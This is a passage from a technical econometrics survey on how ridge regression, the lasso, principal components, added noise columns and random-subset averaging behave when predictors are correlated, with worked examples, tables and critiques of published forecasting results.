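Random Subset Averaging combines many regressions on random subsets of the predictors. Its relative error falls by more than half as the correlation rises, although it appears to get four times worse. Mallows model averaging combines regressions that add the predictors one after another in a fixed order. Its relative error hardly changes in this design, although Cui and Hu count it among the methods that deteriorate under high correlation. Its forecasts are worse than the mean at both correlations.

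The signal strength is the same in both columns, so a stronger signal can't explain the improvement for Random Subset Averaging. The improvement depends on the coefficients all being positive, which places most of the signal in the directions where correlated predictors vary most.

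## Shrinkage and variable selection with correlated predictors

Ridge regression also benefits from correlation when most of the signal lies in the directions in which the predictors vary most.

### How ridge regression treats strong and weak directions

Ridge regression chooses the coefficients that minimise

(1/n) Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + κ Σβⱼ²

where ŷᵢ is the fitted value and κ is the penalty. The solution is (XᵀX + nκI)⁻¹Xᵀy, so the penalty adds κ to every eigenvalue of the correlation matrix before the inversion. Along a direction with eigenvalue λ, this multiplies the OLS estimate by λ/(λ + κ). With κ = 0.5, the factor is 0.94 for an eigenvalue of 7.65 and 0.09 for an eigenvalue of 0.05.

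OLS adds σ²/n to the expected squared forecast error for every direction, strong or weak. If α is the true coefficient along the direction, ridge adds

(σ²/n) × (λ/(λ + κ))² + λα² × (κ/(λ + κ))²

The first term is variance, which falls as κ rises. The second is squared bias, the part of the signal that shrinkage removes.

This example has eight predictors with a common correlation ρ. Errors are in units of σ²/n, and coefficients are in units of σ/√n, the standard error of a coefficient when the predictors are uncorrelated. Every coefficient has size 1. In the last column the signs alternate, so the outcome depends on x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄ + … − x₈.

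| Method | ρ = 0, equal coefficients | ρ = 0.95, equal coefficients | ρ = 0.95, alternating signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No predictors | 8 | 61.2 | 0.4 |
| OLS | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Ridge, κ = 0.5 | 4.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

When the coefficients are equal, raising ρ from 0 to 0.95 cuts the ridge error from 4.4 to 1.2. At ρ = 0, all eight eigenvalues are 1, and each direction adds 0.56 to the error. At ρ = 0.95, the sum of the predictors has an eigenvalue of 7.65 and adds 1.11, while the seven weak directions together add 0.06. The weak directions contain no signal, so ridge can nearly remove them without losing any.

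Because both columns use the same coefficients, the predictable part of the outcome also has a much larger variance at ρ = 0.95. This doesn't explain the gain, since the ridge error is 0.97 when smaller coefficients keep that variance at its ρ = 0 level.

Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, recommend measuring a ridge regression's complexity by its effective degrees of freedom, which, excluding the intercept, are the sum of λ/(λ + κ) over all directions. In the example, this sum falls from 5.3 at ρ = 0 to 1.6 at ρ = 0.95. The regression still has eight coefficients, but its forecasts vary about as much as those of a regression with one or two.

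Hoerl and Kennard introduced ridge regression in 1970 and proved that when n exceeds K, it always forecasts better than OLS for some positive penalty, as Goto and Yamada recall in *Adding Noise to Reduce Noise* (2025). A very small penalty κ lowers the variance in proportion to κ but raises the squared bias only in proportion to κ². But the best penalty depends on the unknown coefficients, and a badly chosen one can make forecasts much worse than OLS. In the running example at ρ = 0.99, a penalty of 0.025 cuts the estimation error from 0.020 to 0.011, while a penalty of 0.5 raises it to 0.17 because the coefficients are large, at ten times σ/√n.

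Forecasters usually choose the penalty κ by cross-validation. They leave out part of the sample, fit the regression to the rest with each candidate penalty, forecast the omitted part, and keep the penalty with the smallest error. Guo and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, the penalty chosen this way does as well as the best possible one in very large samples, but this guarantee does not extend to small samples.

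### When the signal lies in the weak directions

In the last column of the table, ridge does worse than ignoring the predictors. The outcome depends only on differences between near-identical predictors, and these differences barely vary, so using them can reduce the error by at most 0.4. Ridge achieves about a sixth of that reduction. It also keeps 94 per cent of the estimated coefficient on the sum of the predictors, although the true coefficient is zero, and this adds 0.88 to the error.

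The results also depend on the size of the coefficients. When the signs alternate, ridge at κ = 0.5 beats using no predictors once the coefficients are about 3.7 times as large, and OLS beats ridge once they are about 4.6 times as large. Ridge therefore works well with correlated predictors when most of the signal lies along the strong directions. Morris and Lieberman call this property validity concentration, and whether it holds can't be determined from the correlations among the predictors.

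The same condition determines whether ridge protects against a change in correlation. If ρ falls from 0.99 to zero after estimation, OLS has an average estimation error of 1.0 in the running example. Ridge with κ = 0.025 has an error of only 0.09, because it shrinks the badly estimated difference between the coefficients to less than a third of its OLS estimate, and the true difference is zero. If the true coefficients were 2 and 0 instead of 1 and 1, ridge would have an error of 1.1, slightly worse than OLS.

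### Principal components and common factors

Principal components regression, which keeps only the directions in which the predictors vary most, does about as well as ridge in the eight-predictor example. With one component and ρ = 0.95, its error is 1.0 for equal coefficients and 1.4 for alternating signs. Like ridge, it therefore does better when the coefficients align with those directions, but the analyst also has to choose how many directions to keep.

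Macroeconomic forecasters have a reason to expect alignment. In the model that Stock and Watson developed around 2000, a few unobserved factors drive both the outcome and a large set of predictors:

xₜ = Λfₜ + uₜ and yₜ₊ₕ = γᵀfₜ + eₜ₊ₕ

Here fₜ holds the factors at time t, Λ their effects on the predictors (the loadings), γ their effects on the outcome, uₜ the part of each predictor that the factors do not explain, and h the number of periods ahead. The proxies in the previous section are the one-factor case. If the factors affect most of the predictors, they produce a few very large eigenvalues, and the signal lies along the corresponding eigenvectors. With fifty proxies and 100 observations, the error is 1.06 for OLS and about 0.05 for ridge with κ = 3, which is close to the 0.03 for a regression on the proxies' average.

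Boot and Keijsers (2025), in *Diffusion index forecasts under weaker loadings*, compare the two methods under this model. Principal components regression multiplies each direction by one or zero, while ridge multiplies it by a number in between. De Mol and colleagues found in 2008 that ridge forecasts approach the best possible forecast as the data grow, but perhaps more slowly than principal components forecasts. Boot and Keijsers prove that both approach it at the same speed when the factors are strong, but that ridge can be slower when the factors are weak and the predictors far outnumber the observations. A weak factor has a smaller eigenvalue, so the ridge penalty must be smaller to preserve it, and a smaller penalty removes less noise from the other directions.

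They then forecast US macroeconomic and financial series from large public datasets. When the estimation window had more observations than predictors, principal components forecast better than the shrinkage methods in only about 10 per cent of cases. When it had a third as many observations as predictors, the figure rose to nearly 40 per cent. This increase agrees with their theory, but shrinkage was still more accurate in most cases. That may be partly because, in their simulations with weak factors and small samples, principal components lost accuracy when the unexplained parts of the predictors were correlated over time, while ridge stayed fairly stable.

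Neither method uses the outcome to set how much a direction is shrunk. *An Empirical Comparison of Methods for Forecasting Using Many Predictors* (Stock and Watson, 2004) describes alternatives that do. It starts from uncorrelated predictors, such as principal components, and shows that several forecasting methods amount to multiplying each OLS coefficient by a factor that depends on its t-statistic. Keeping only the significant components gives those components a factor of one and the rest a factor of zero. Bagging, which repeats this selection on many resampled versions of the data and averages the results, gives a factor that changes smoothly with the t-statistic. With a cut-off of 1.96, the paper's formula gives a factor of 0.42 at a t-statistic of 1, 0.70 at 1.96 and 0.93 at 3.

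Methods of this kind can keep a weak direction if it clearly predicts the outcome. They would not have helped in the example with alternating signs, where the signal's true t-statistic is only 0.63.

### The lasso and unstable selection

The lasso penalises the sum of the absolute coefficients instead of the sum of their squares. It sets some coefficients to exactly zero, so it selects predictors as well as shrinking them. With two identical predictors, coefficients of 2 and 0 have the same lasso penalty as 1 and 1, and both pairs give the same forecasts. The ridge penalty is twice as large for 2 and 0 as for 1 and 1, so ridge always splits the effect equally. When the predictors are nearly identical, random variation in the sample determines how the lasso divides the effect, and it often assigns the whole effect to one of them.

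If the lasso in the running example minimises half the average squared error plus 0.1 times the sum of the absolute coefficients, it drops a predictor when its OLS coefficient is below 0.1/(1 + ρ). With normal noise, this almost never happens at ρ = 0, but the lasso drops one of the two predictors in 18 per cent of samples at ρ = 0.99 and in 67 per cent at ρ = 0.999. It drops x₁ as often as x₂, although both have a true coefficient of 1. The selection is therefore unstable, but the forecasts hardly change. At ρ = 0.999, a forecast from x₁ alone typically differs from one based on x₂ alone by less than 0.1, while the noise in the outcome has a standard deviation of 1.

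Xu, Fisher and Hong (2020), in *Accuracy and stability of solar variable selection comparison under complicated dependence structures*, describe a possible case in medical data. The outcome is the level of a blood marker in 97 men with prostate cancer. Two of the eight predictors, the Gleason score (a grade of how aggressive the tumour is) and the percentage of high Gleason grades on record, have a correlation of 0.75. The lasso dropped the Gleason score and kept the other seven predictors. Xu and colleagues call this counterintuitive because 35 of the men have a percentage of zero but a Gleason score of 6.

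That argument is weak because those 35 men all have the same Gleason score, so the score can't distinguish them either. The collinearity is also moderate, since the other predictors explain 59.5 per cent of the variance of the Gleason score, which gives a VIF of about 2.5. A single fit to a single sample can't show that selection is unstable. The lasso omitted the Gleason score because it added too little to the forecast once the percentage was in the regression, which is no evidence that tumour grade is irrelevant.

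### The elastic net

The elastic net combines the two penalties. The squared part pushes similar predictors towards similar coefficients, while the absolute part can still set coefficients to zero. In the running example at ρ = 0.999, adding 0.005 times the sum of squared coefficients to the lasso's objective divides the difference between the two coefficients by eleven. The chance of dropping either predictor then falls from 67 per cent to almost zero.

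In the prostate data, the elastic net kept all eight predictors, including both Gleason measures. Xu and colleagues also tried it on Sydney house prices, with 57 predictors that are more strongly correlated. The elastic net kept all 57 and the lasso kept 44. Their own method, which averages the order in which predictors enter the regression across subsamples, kept nine with only a slightly worse fit. The elastic net's selection was stable here because it dropped nothing, which is fine for forecasting but doesn't help someone who wants a short list. Xu and colleagues also cite Jia and Yu, who found that the elastic net is only marginally better than the lasso at identifying the right predictors and tends to fail in the same cases.

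### How well the lasso forecasts

A basic guarantee for lasso forecasts holds whatever the correlations. Let κ now be the lasso penalty, with the squared-error part again halved. If κ is at least as large as the biggest value of |xⱼᵀe|/n among the predictors, the average squared error at the sample's own predictor values, measured against the noise-free outcome, is at most

4κ Σ|βⱼ|

The proof uses the fact that the lasso's objective is no higher at its solution than at the true coefficients. The condition on κ limits how much of the difference can come from fitting noise.

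Correlation can even improve this guarantee. The quantity |xⱼᵀe|/n measures how far predictor j happens to line up with the noise. With 100 observations, σ² = 1 and 100 uncorrelated predictors, the largest of these values averages about 0.27. If the 100 predictors are nearly identical, they all line up with the noise to the same degree, and the average is only 0.08. A penalty less than a third as large is then typically enough, and the bound shrinks in proportion. (It is an upper limit on the error, so the actual error need not shrink as much.)

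The guarantee is rather loose, though, and stronger ones generally need limits on correlation. Liao, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Economic Forecasts Using Many Noises*, argue that common factors hurt the lasso in economic data because the strong correlations slow its convergence and the factors spread the signal over so many predictors that no small subset captures it.

*Can Machines Learn Weak Signals* puts more weight on another problem. Its theory shows that when signals are weak, ridge can still beat a forecast of zero but the lasso can't. Its analysis of six economic data sets suggests that weak signals may limit the lasso more than a lack of sparsity does (sparsity means that only a few predictors matter). The eight-predictor example, with ρ = 0, normal noise and the best penalty for each method, separates the two explanations:

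| True coefficients | No predictors | Ridge | Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight equal 1 | 8 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| One equals 2.8, the rest 0 | 8 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| One equals 1, the rest 0 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.98 |

The lasso does best when one predictor has a large effect. In the last row, only one predictor has an effect here too, but that effect is no larger than its standard error. A penalty high enough to remove the seven useless predictors also removes most of the useful predictor's estimated effect, so the lasso gains almost nothing.

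### More predictors than observations

When K exceeds n, collinearity is perfect, and many different sets of coefficients reproduce the sample's outcomes exactly. The minimum-norm fit is the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients:

β̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

It is also what ridge regression approaches as its penalty goes to zero, hence its other name, ridgeless regression.

A perfect fit to noisy data gives very poor forecasts when the number of predictors K is close to the sample size n, but increasing K further lowers the forecast variance again. With uncorrelated normal predictors, this variance averages σ²n/(K − n − 1). For n = 100 and σ² = 1, it is 11 with 110 predictors, 1.0 with 200 and 0.11 with 1,000. The variance falls because the fit spreads the noise over more coefficients, and the resulting errors mostly cancel in a new case.

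The fit also loses some of the signal. With uncorrelated predictors, it shrinks the coefficients on average to n/K of their true values, which is a 90 per cent reduction with 1,000 predictors. Given both the bias and the variance, the fit predicts better than ignoring the predictors only if the predictable part of the outcome has a larger variance than the noise, which is rare in economics.

Correlated predictors can avoid most of this loss. With 1,000 proxies for a single factor, the direction of their sum has an eigenvalue of about 500, and the minimum-norm fit keeps about 99 per cent of the coefficient along it. The other 999 directions are weak, and together they act much like a ridge penalty that shrinks the coefficients along them heavily but the coefficient on the sum only slightly.

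### Adding pure noise

In *Economic Forecasts Using Many Noises*, Liao and colleagues propose creating such a penalty deliberately, by adding columns of random numbers to the predictors and computing the minimum-norm fit. In their best-known test, they forecast the annual US equity premium (the return on shares above that on a safe asset) from 16 standard predictors, using data from 1948 to 2015 and estimating each regression on a 17-year window. With 300 to 6,000 noise columns, they reported an out-of-sample R² of about 10 per cent, meaning that the total squared forecast error was about 10 per cent lower than that of a benchmark, the average return within each window.

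The random numbers contain no information about returns. Goto and Yamada, who apply the method to individual stocks, derive its effect step by step. Let Z hold m noise columns, with enough of them that the total number of columns exceeds n. The coefficients of the original predictors are then

Xᵀ(XXᵀ + ZZᵀ)⁻¹y

Each diagonal entry of ZZᵀ is a sum of m squares that average 1, so it is close to m. Each off-diagonal entry is a sum of m products that average zero. With 1,000 columns, the diagonal entries are typically within about 45 of 1,000, and the off-diagonal entries within about 32 of zero. When m is much larger than n, ZZᵀ is therefore roughly m times the identity matrix, and the formula becomes approximately that of ridge regression with κ = m/n. The coefficient along each direction of the original predictors shrinks by the factor λ/(λ + m/n).

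(The opposite construction gives ridge exactly. *Synthetic Priors* (2026) restates the known result that ridge is the same as OLS on a sample with K artificial observations. In each of these, one predictor has a fixed non-zero value, while the others and the outcome are zero. Noise columns add predictors to the table, while these add rows.)

This equivalence makes it hard to accept a theorem in the 2023 version, which states that no ridge penalty can match the minimum-norm fit with added noise when the number of informative predictors is a fixed fraction of the number of observations. A ridge with κ = m/n should give nearly the same forecasts. The current version, retitled *Benign Overfitting in Economic Forecasting via Noise Regularization*, no longer lists this theorem among its main results and treats that ridge as the natural benchmark. It argues that random shrinkage causes less bias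 than a fixed penalty of the same average size. In simulations, forecasts from the fit with added noise, averaged over 50 draws, had errors 0.4 to 2.7 per cent lower than those of a cross-validated ridge.

### What happened to the 10 per cent

The 10 per cent figure still appeared in a 2025 version, *Does Noise Hurt Economic Forecasts?*, which extended the range to 10,000 noise columns, but it is not in the current version. There, Liao and colleagues use 15 predictors and 20-year windows to forecast returns for 1960 to 2024, and compare the forecasts with the average of all past returns. The R² is 1.81 per cent for annual returns, 1.08 for quarterly and 0.37 for monthly.

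Several things changed at once, so the fall has no single clear cause, but the old benchmark was easy to beat because an average of 17 annual returns is a noisy estimate. If the true mean return were constant, someone who knew it and forecast it every year would have an R² of 5.6 per cent against that benchmark, without using any predictors. Against a 60-year average, the R² would be 1.6 per cent. The original test also had only 51 forecasts.

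The amount of shrinkage raises another doubt about the original result. Suppose the predictors were standardised and the regression had a free intercept. With 400 noise columns and 17 observations, κ is about 24, so even if all 16 predictors were perfectly correlated, the coefficient on their common direction would shrink to at most 41 per cent of its unshrunk value. With 6,800 columns, it would shrink to 4 per cent, and the forecasts would be close to the window's average, which has an R² of zero by definition. Yet the reported score stayed near 10 per cent across this range. This may be because the predictors were not centred and so partly acted as a constant term.

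In the current version, the number of columns is about 50 times the number of observations at all three frequencies, so shrinkage is again very heavy. Ridge regression with a cross-validated penalty had an annual R² of −11.92 per cent. With the matching penalty, ridge should predict about as well as adding noise columns does, so the gap between the two methods probably comes from how the penalties were chosen. Liao and colleagues chose the number of noise columns using data from before 1960, while the ridge penalty came from five-fold cross-validation.

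### Criticism of heavily overfitted return forecasts

The main criticism from 2025 and 2026 concerns a related method. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou had reported that they could time the stock market with thousands of random Fourier features, which are sines and cosines of random combinations of a few predictors. Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, shows that when the features far outnumber the observations, the forecast becomes an average of the returns in the training window, weighted by how similar the predictors were in each month to their current values. Nagel explains that recent months get the most weight because the predictors change slowly, so the method amounts to betting that recent returns will continue. When he applied it to artificial data in which returns tend to reverse, it still amounted to that bet and performed badly.

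His argument seems to extend to added noise. When the penalty is heavy, the forecast is close to a sum of past outcomes, each weighted by x₀ᵀxᵢ/m, where x₀ holds today's predictor values and xᵢ those of past observation i. When the predictors change slowly, these weights also tend to be larger for recent observations.

Guo and colleagues found that the error of ridgeless forecasts with random features fell as the number of features grew, but stayed above that of the historical average. Ridge with a very large penalty did better than the ridgeless fit, and its forecasts were almost identical to the historical average. They prove that if the true slopes are all zero, the best penalty is infinite. Models that used the actual economic predictors did not significantly outperform models that used randomly resampled ones. They attribute the earlier success to uncentred features, which let the forecasts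 track the historical average. *Is sophistication a panacea?* (2026) also finds that ridge on random features needs a minimum penalty to beat a forecast of zero on monthly returns, about 0.0013 in one setting.

None of these critics tests the added-noise method, and their objections apply mainly to stock returns, where there may be hardly any signal. Liao and colleagues also use the method to forecast changes in US inflation from 102 macroeconomic series, with a squared error of 0.982 against 1.102 for cross-validated ridge. For economic growth across countries, the figures were 0.940 and 1.193. A few common factors plausibly drive much of the variation in such data, so there is a signal for heavy shrinkage to preserve. But these comparisons do not show that adding noise columns works better than an ordinary ridge penalty of the same size.

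## When a random subset of predictors is better conditioned

Adding noise columns shrinks coefficients by widening the design matrix. A forecaster can also narrow the matrix by drawing k of the K predictors at random and regressing the outcome on those alone. Cui and Hu claim that such draws produce well-conditioned design matrices with high probability. Whether they do depends mostly on the kind of collinearity among the predictors.

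### Why the condition number can't rise

The correlation matrix of a subset is the full correlation matrix with the rows and columns of the omitted predictors deleted. In 1829, Cauchy proved that the eigenvalues of the smaller matrix interlace with those of the larger one. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_K be the eigenvalues for all K predictors and ν₁ ≥ … ≥ ν_k those for the subset. Then for every i from 1 to k,

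λᵢ ≥ νᵢ ≥ λᵢ₊K₋k

*Unitarily invariant norms* (2026) gives a modern statement and proof of the interlace theorem, and Fisk's *A very short proof of Cauchy's interlace theorem* proves it in two sentences.

Dropping predictors can't raise the condition number, which depends only on the largest and smallest eigenvalues. These are the highest and lowest variances that a weighted combination of the predictors can have when the squared weights add up to one. Any combination of the k retained predictors is also a combination of all K, with zero weight on the rest, so the subset can't have a higher maximum or a lower minimum. The VIFs can't rise either, because regressing a predictor on fewer others never explains more of its variance.

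Interlacing also limits the improvement. If a subset contains two predictors with a positive correlation r, its condition number is at least (1 + r)/(1 − r), the condition number of that pair alone. A subset containing a pair with a correlation of 0.99 therefore has a condition number of at least 199.

### Near-duplicate pairs

Suppose 100 predictors form 50 pairs, with a correlation of 0.99 within each pair and none between pairs. The condition number is 199. A subset with no complete pair consists of uncorrelated predictors, so its condition number is 1, but including even one complete pair raises it to 199.

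The chance of avoiding complete pairs is the product of the chances at each draw. The first predictor can be any of the 100. The second can be any of the remaining 99 except the first one's partner, which leaves 98. The third can be 96 of the remaining 98, and so on.

| Subset size | Chance of no complete pair | Average number of complete pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 0.10 |
| 10 | 61% | 0.45 |
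| 20 | 9% | 1.9 |
| 50 | practically zero | 12.4 |

Including both predictors from a correlated pair inflates the variance of only their two coefficient estimates. In a subset of ten with one such pair, those two coefficients have a VIF of 50 and the other eight have a VIF of 1.

Small subsets do well here for the same reason that a small group of people probably has no shared birthdays, and the advantage disappears just as quickly. Tropp, in *On the Conditioning of Random Subdictionaries*, uses exact duplicates as a warning: his matrix contains two copies of each of d uncorrelated columns. A random draw that averages m columns includes some column twice with a probability of about 1 − exp(−m²/4d), which passes one half when m is around 1.7√d. (Tropp says duplicates are usual once m reaches √d/2. The chance there is only about 6 per cent, so this looks like a slip.)

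Tropp contrasts this with a theorem of Bourgain and Tzafriri, which guarantees that there is a well-conditioned subset of size at least some constant times K/λ₁. In the example with 50 pairs, K/λ₁ is about 50, and taking one predictor from each pair gives 50 uncorrelated predictors. But a random draw of 50 predictors will almost never include exactly one from each pair.

Schnass (2026), in *Conditioning of incoherent sub-dictionaries sampled from a coherent dictionary*, observes that uniform draws from strongly correlated columns are usually ill-conditioned, and studies a remedy that rejects any subset containing a pair whose correlation exceeds a chosen threshold. In the example with 50 pairs, this would reject 39 per cent of subsets of ten, and the rest would all have a condition number of 1. Schnass proves a general guarantee for such schemes, but its constants are too large to cover an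 example with only 100 predictors.

### Correlation between neighbours

In Cui and Hu's main simulations, the predictors are ordered, and two that are j places apart have a correlation of ρʲ. Fikioris (2018) collects the known facts about this correlation matrix in *Spectral properties of Kac-Murdock-Szegö matrices with a complex parameter*. Its inverse is zero except on the diagonal and right next to it, so the other predictors add nothing to a linear prediction of a predictor from its immediate neighbours. As the number of predictors K grows, the eigenvalues spread over the range from (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) to (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.9, the condition number is about 340 with 100 predictors and approaches 361 as K increases.

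Cui and Hu include each predictor with probability q. They remark that the chance of drawing any pair with a correlation above t is of order

Kq² log t / log ρ

The formula comes from counting pairs. Two predictors have a correlation above t only if they are fewer than log t/log ρ places apart, which is 6.6 places for ρ = 0.9 and t = 0.5. There are roughly K log t/log ρ such pairs, and each is in the draw with probability q². Multiplying the two gives the approximate expected number of close pairs in the draw, which approximates the probability of at least one such pair only when it is well below 1.

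The last column of this table gives the exact chance, for ρ = 0.9 and t = 0.5:

| K | q | Average subset size | Value of the formula | Chance of a close pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 5 | 0.16 | 13% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 5 | 1.6 | 65% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 6.6 | 97% |

The remark is therefore reassuring only if the average subset size, Kq, is small compared with √K. Cui and Hu's simulations often fall outside that range. The last row combines a version of their method that fixes q at 0.1 with a design that has 100 predictors, so Kq and √K are both 10.

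A close pair isn't always a serious problem, since two predictors with a correlation of 0.5 have a condition number of only 3. Two immediate neighbours have a condition number of 19, and about 21 per cent of draws contain such a pair when K = 100 and q = 0.05. If a draw has no close pair, its members are at least seven places apart and its condition number is at most about 8, far below 340.

When Cui and Hu chose q by cross-validation, it was generally smaller at ρ = 0.9 than at ρ = 0.1. They attribute this to multicollinearity. Redundancy may equally explain it, because a smaller subset loses less information when an omitted predictor's neighbours can replace it. The cross-validation results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

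### Exact identities

A random subset is most likely to break an exact identity when the identity involves many predictors, because the identity remains only if the subset includes all of them. In the national accounts, for example, consumption, investment, government spending and net exports add up to GDP. If these five series are among 100 predictors, a random subset of ten includes all five about three times in a million, and a subset of 50 includes them less than 3 per cent of the time. If each predictor is instead included independently with probability q, an identity among m predictors remains with probability qᵐ.

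Breaking the identity doesn't always remove the collinearity. In the earlier example, there are ten uncorrelated predictors and an eleventh that is their rescaled sum. Leaving out the sum gives a condition number of 1, but leaving out one of the other ten gives 38, because the remaining nine still explain 90 per cent of the sum's variance. A subset of five that includes the sum has a condition number of 4.4. In the national accounts, omitting a component that hardly varies would leave an almost exact relation among the other four series.

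### One common factor

Now let all 100 predictors have a correlation of 0.9 with one another, as they would if a single factor drove them all. The largest eigenvalue is 1 + 99 × 0.9 = 90.1, and the other 99 are all 0.1. For smaller subsets, the figures are:

| Predictors | Largest eigenvalue | Smallest eigenvalue | Condition number | VIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.1 | 0.1 | 901 | 9.9 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 0.1 | 91 | 9.0 |
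| 5 | 4.6 | 0.1 | 46 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 19 | 5.3 |

A subset of ten has a condition number a tenth as large, but for the same noise variance, the standard error of a coefficient falls by only about 5 per cent. The coefficients' uncertainty comes from the small eigenvalues, which don't change. Interlacing guarantees this, because all but one of the subset's eigenvalues lie between two eigenvalues of the full matrix that are both 0.1.

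The condition number falls because the largest eigenvalue does. Tropp's later monograph, *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015), shows that this is typical. When k of K columns are selected at random, the largest eigenvalue is roughly k/K of its original value, plus a fluctuation term. Here k/K of the original value is 9.0, and the subset's largest eigenvalue is 9.1.

Rejecting correlated pairs would not help, because every pair has the same correlation, so any cut-off below 0.9 would leave only one predictor. This is a problem for the claim that random subsets mitigate multicollinearity, since macroeconomic series and asset returns, two of the three fields Cui and Hu mention, are standard examples of data with common factors.

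### Too many predictors for the sample

Collinearity can also arise by chance. If the predictors are independent, their population correlation matrix has a condition number of 1, but a finite sample always has some accidental correlations. With many predictors, these correlations add up until some combinations of the predictors barely vary in the sample.

The Bai–Yin law, as *Risk of the Least Squares Minimum Norm Estimator* (2019) states it, gives the size of the effect. For large n and K, the singular values of X/√n range from 1 − √(K/n) to 1 + √(K/n), so the sample condition number is roughly

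[(1 + √(K/n)) / (1 − √(K/n))]²

With n = 200, the condition number is about 1,440 for 180 predictors and 3.4 for 18. *Moment bounds for condition numbers and singular values* (2026) notes that the smallest singular value goes to zero as K/n approaches one, so the condition number grows without bound.

Here a smaller subset improves the small eigenvalues as well as the large ones. For normal predictors, the variance of a coefficient averages σ²/(n − K − 1), which is 10.5 times σ²/n with all 180 predictors and 1.1 times σ²/n with 18. However, σ² is larger in the smaller regression because it includes the effects of the 162 omitted predictors. If those effects are large, the coefficients may be no more precise than before.

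### A general theorem and its constants

The best-known general result is in Tropp's paper on random subdictionaries (his term for subsets of the columns of a matrix). Let μ be the largest absolute correlation between any two of the K predictors, and λ₁ the largest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix. Draw k predictors at random. If

√(μ² k log(k + 1) · s) + kλ₁/K ≤ cδ

for some s of at least 1, then with a probability of at least 1 − k⁻ˢ, all eigenvalues of the subset's correlation matrix lie within δ of 1. The number c is a fixed constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. With δ = 0.5, the condition number is then at most 3.

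The first term limits the pairwise correlations, and the second is the largest eigenvalue multiplied by the fraction of predictors in the subset. The near-duplicate pairs make the first term too large, and the common factor makes both too large. Correlation between neighbours also makes the first term too large, although small subsets often avoid close pairs. Tropp warns that the theory may give poor results for such localised correlations. He says much stronger estimates are possible, but with "awful" constants.

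A much simpler bound puts the eigenvalues of every subset, random or not, within (k − 1)μ of 1. If no correlation exceeds 0.05, any ten predictors have eigenvalues between 0.55 and 1.45. But when K is larger than n, the correlations can't all be small. With 1,000 predictors and 100 observations, at least one correlation is above 0.09, so the simple bound can't guarantee linear independence for more than 11 predictors. Under favourable conditions, Tropp's theorem allows subsets of order n/log n, but its bound is nearly certain to hold rather than certain.

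These results are about large matrices, and the constants matter a great deal in ordinary regressions. *Coherence-Based Performance Guarantees of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (2012) uses an earlier explicit version that requires every correlation to be below 1/(240 log K). For 180 predictors this limit is 0.0008, while chance correlations in a sample of 200 are typically around 0.07.

Chrétien and Darses (2011), in *Invertibility of random submatrices via tail-decoupling and a Matrix Chernoff Inequality*, improve the constants by a large factor. They also limit the correlations, and require

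k ≤ δ²K / (4(1 + α)e²λ₁ log K)

where α is at least 1 and δ is below 1. The chance of failure is then at most 216/K^α. In the example with 180 independent predictors and 200 observations, λ₁ is about 3.8. Even with the most lenient choices of α and δ, the largest subset allowed has 0.15 predictors, and the bound on the chance of failure is 1.2. With the same λ₁, the theorem could cover subsets of 18 only if there were more than 40,000 predictors.

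Yet the Bai–Yin law shows that subsets of 18 predictors are well conditioned in that example. The theorems explain which features of the correlation matrix matter, but for a real data set, drawing some subsets and computing the eigenvalues of their correlation matrices is much more informative.

### What the omitted predictors cost

A smaller subset of predictors can improve OLS forecasts only by leaving fewer coefficients to estimate, not through better conditioning in itself. It also loses the signal in the omitted predictors.

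Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, derive the exact result for one random subset of independent normal predictors. Let B be the variance of the predictable part of the outcome. For k up to n − 2, the MSFE is

((1 − k/K)B + σ²) × (1 + k/(n − k − 1))

The first factor falls as k grows, because the regression omits less signal, and the second rises. When K is below n − 1, their product either rises or falls all the way from k = 0 to k = K, so it is best to use either no predictors or all of them. With K = 180 and n = 200, using none is best if B is less than 9.5σ², and using all 180 is best if B is greater. A subset of 18 is never best, even though it has a far lower condition number than the full set.

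Correlation changes this, because retained predictors can absorb part of the effect of omitted ones. For correlated normal predictors, the formula still works if we count as omitted signal only what the retained predictors can't explain. The next table shows the average MSFE when a random ten of 100 predictors are kept, with equal coefficients, n = 200, and both B and σ² equal to 1. The MSFE is 2.00 with no predictors and 2.01 with all 100, whatever their correlations.

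| Correlation among the 100 predictors | Share of signal lost | MSFE with ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 2.00 |
| 50 pairs, 0.99 within each | 81% | 1.91 |
| Neighbours, 0.9ʲ at j places apart | 23% | 1.29 |
| One common factor, all 0.9 | 1% | 1.06 |

In the second row, small subsets usually remove the collinearity but lose most of the signal, because ten predictors can substitute for their own partners but not for the 40 or so pairs that are missing entirely. With one common factor, small subsets leave the VIFs almost unchanged, but any ten predictors contain nearly everything that the other 90 could add. That overlap in predictive information depends on the equal coefficients, which put all of the signal in the strongest direction.

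## Averaging forecasts over many random subsets

A regression on a random subset of the predictors omits part of the signal, and which part depends on the subset. Averaging the forecasts from many subsets cancels much of the error due to this random selection.

### The algorithm

Elliott and colleagues introduced the method in 2013 as complete subset regression. For a chosen subset size k, random subset regression has three steps:

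1. Draw k of the K predictors at random, with every subset of that size equally likely.
2. Regress the outcome on these predictors by OLS and compute the forecast.
3. Repeat this many times and take the plain average of the forecasts.

The complete version averages the forecasts from every subset of k predictors. This is feasible with 12 predictors, which have only 220 subsets of three, but 100 predictors have about 17 trillion subsets of ten, so with many predictors a forecaster has to draw subsets at random. Boot and Nibbering (2016), in *Forecasting Using Random Subspace Methods*, also let a few variables, such as past values of the outcome, stay in every regression.

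Averaging the forecasts is the same as averaging the coefficients, counting a predictor's coefficient as zero in any regression that omits it. In the running example with k = 1, there are two regressions, one on each predictor. The averaged coefficient of x₁ is (β̂₁ + ρβ̂₂)/2, where β̂₁ and β̂₂ are the estimates from the full regression. If those estimates are 1.7 and 0.3 at ρ = 0.99, the averaged coefficients are 1.00 and 0.99.

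The average estimation errors are:

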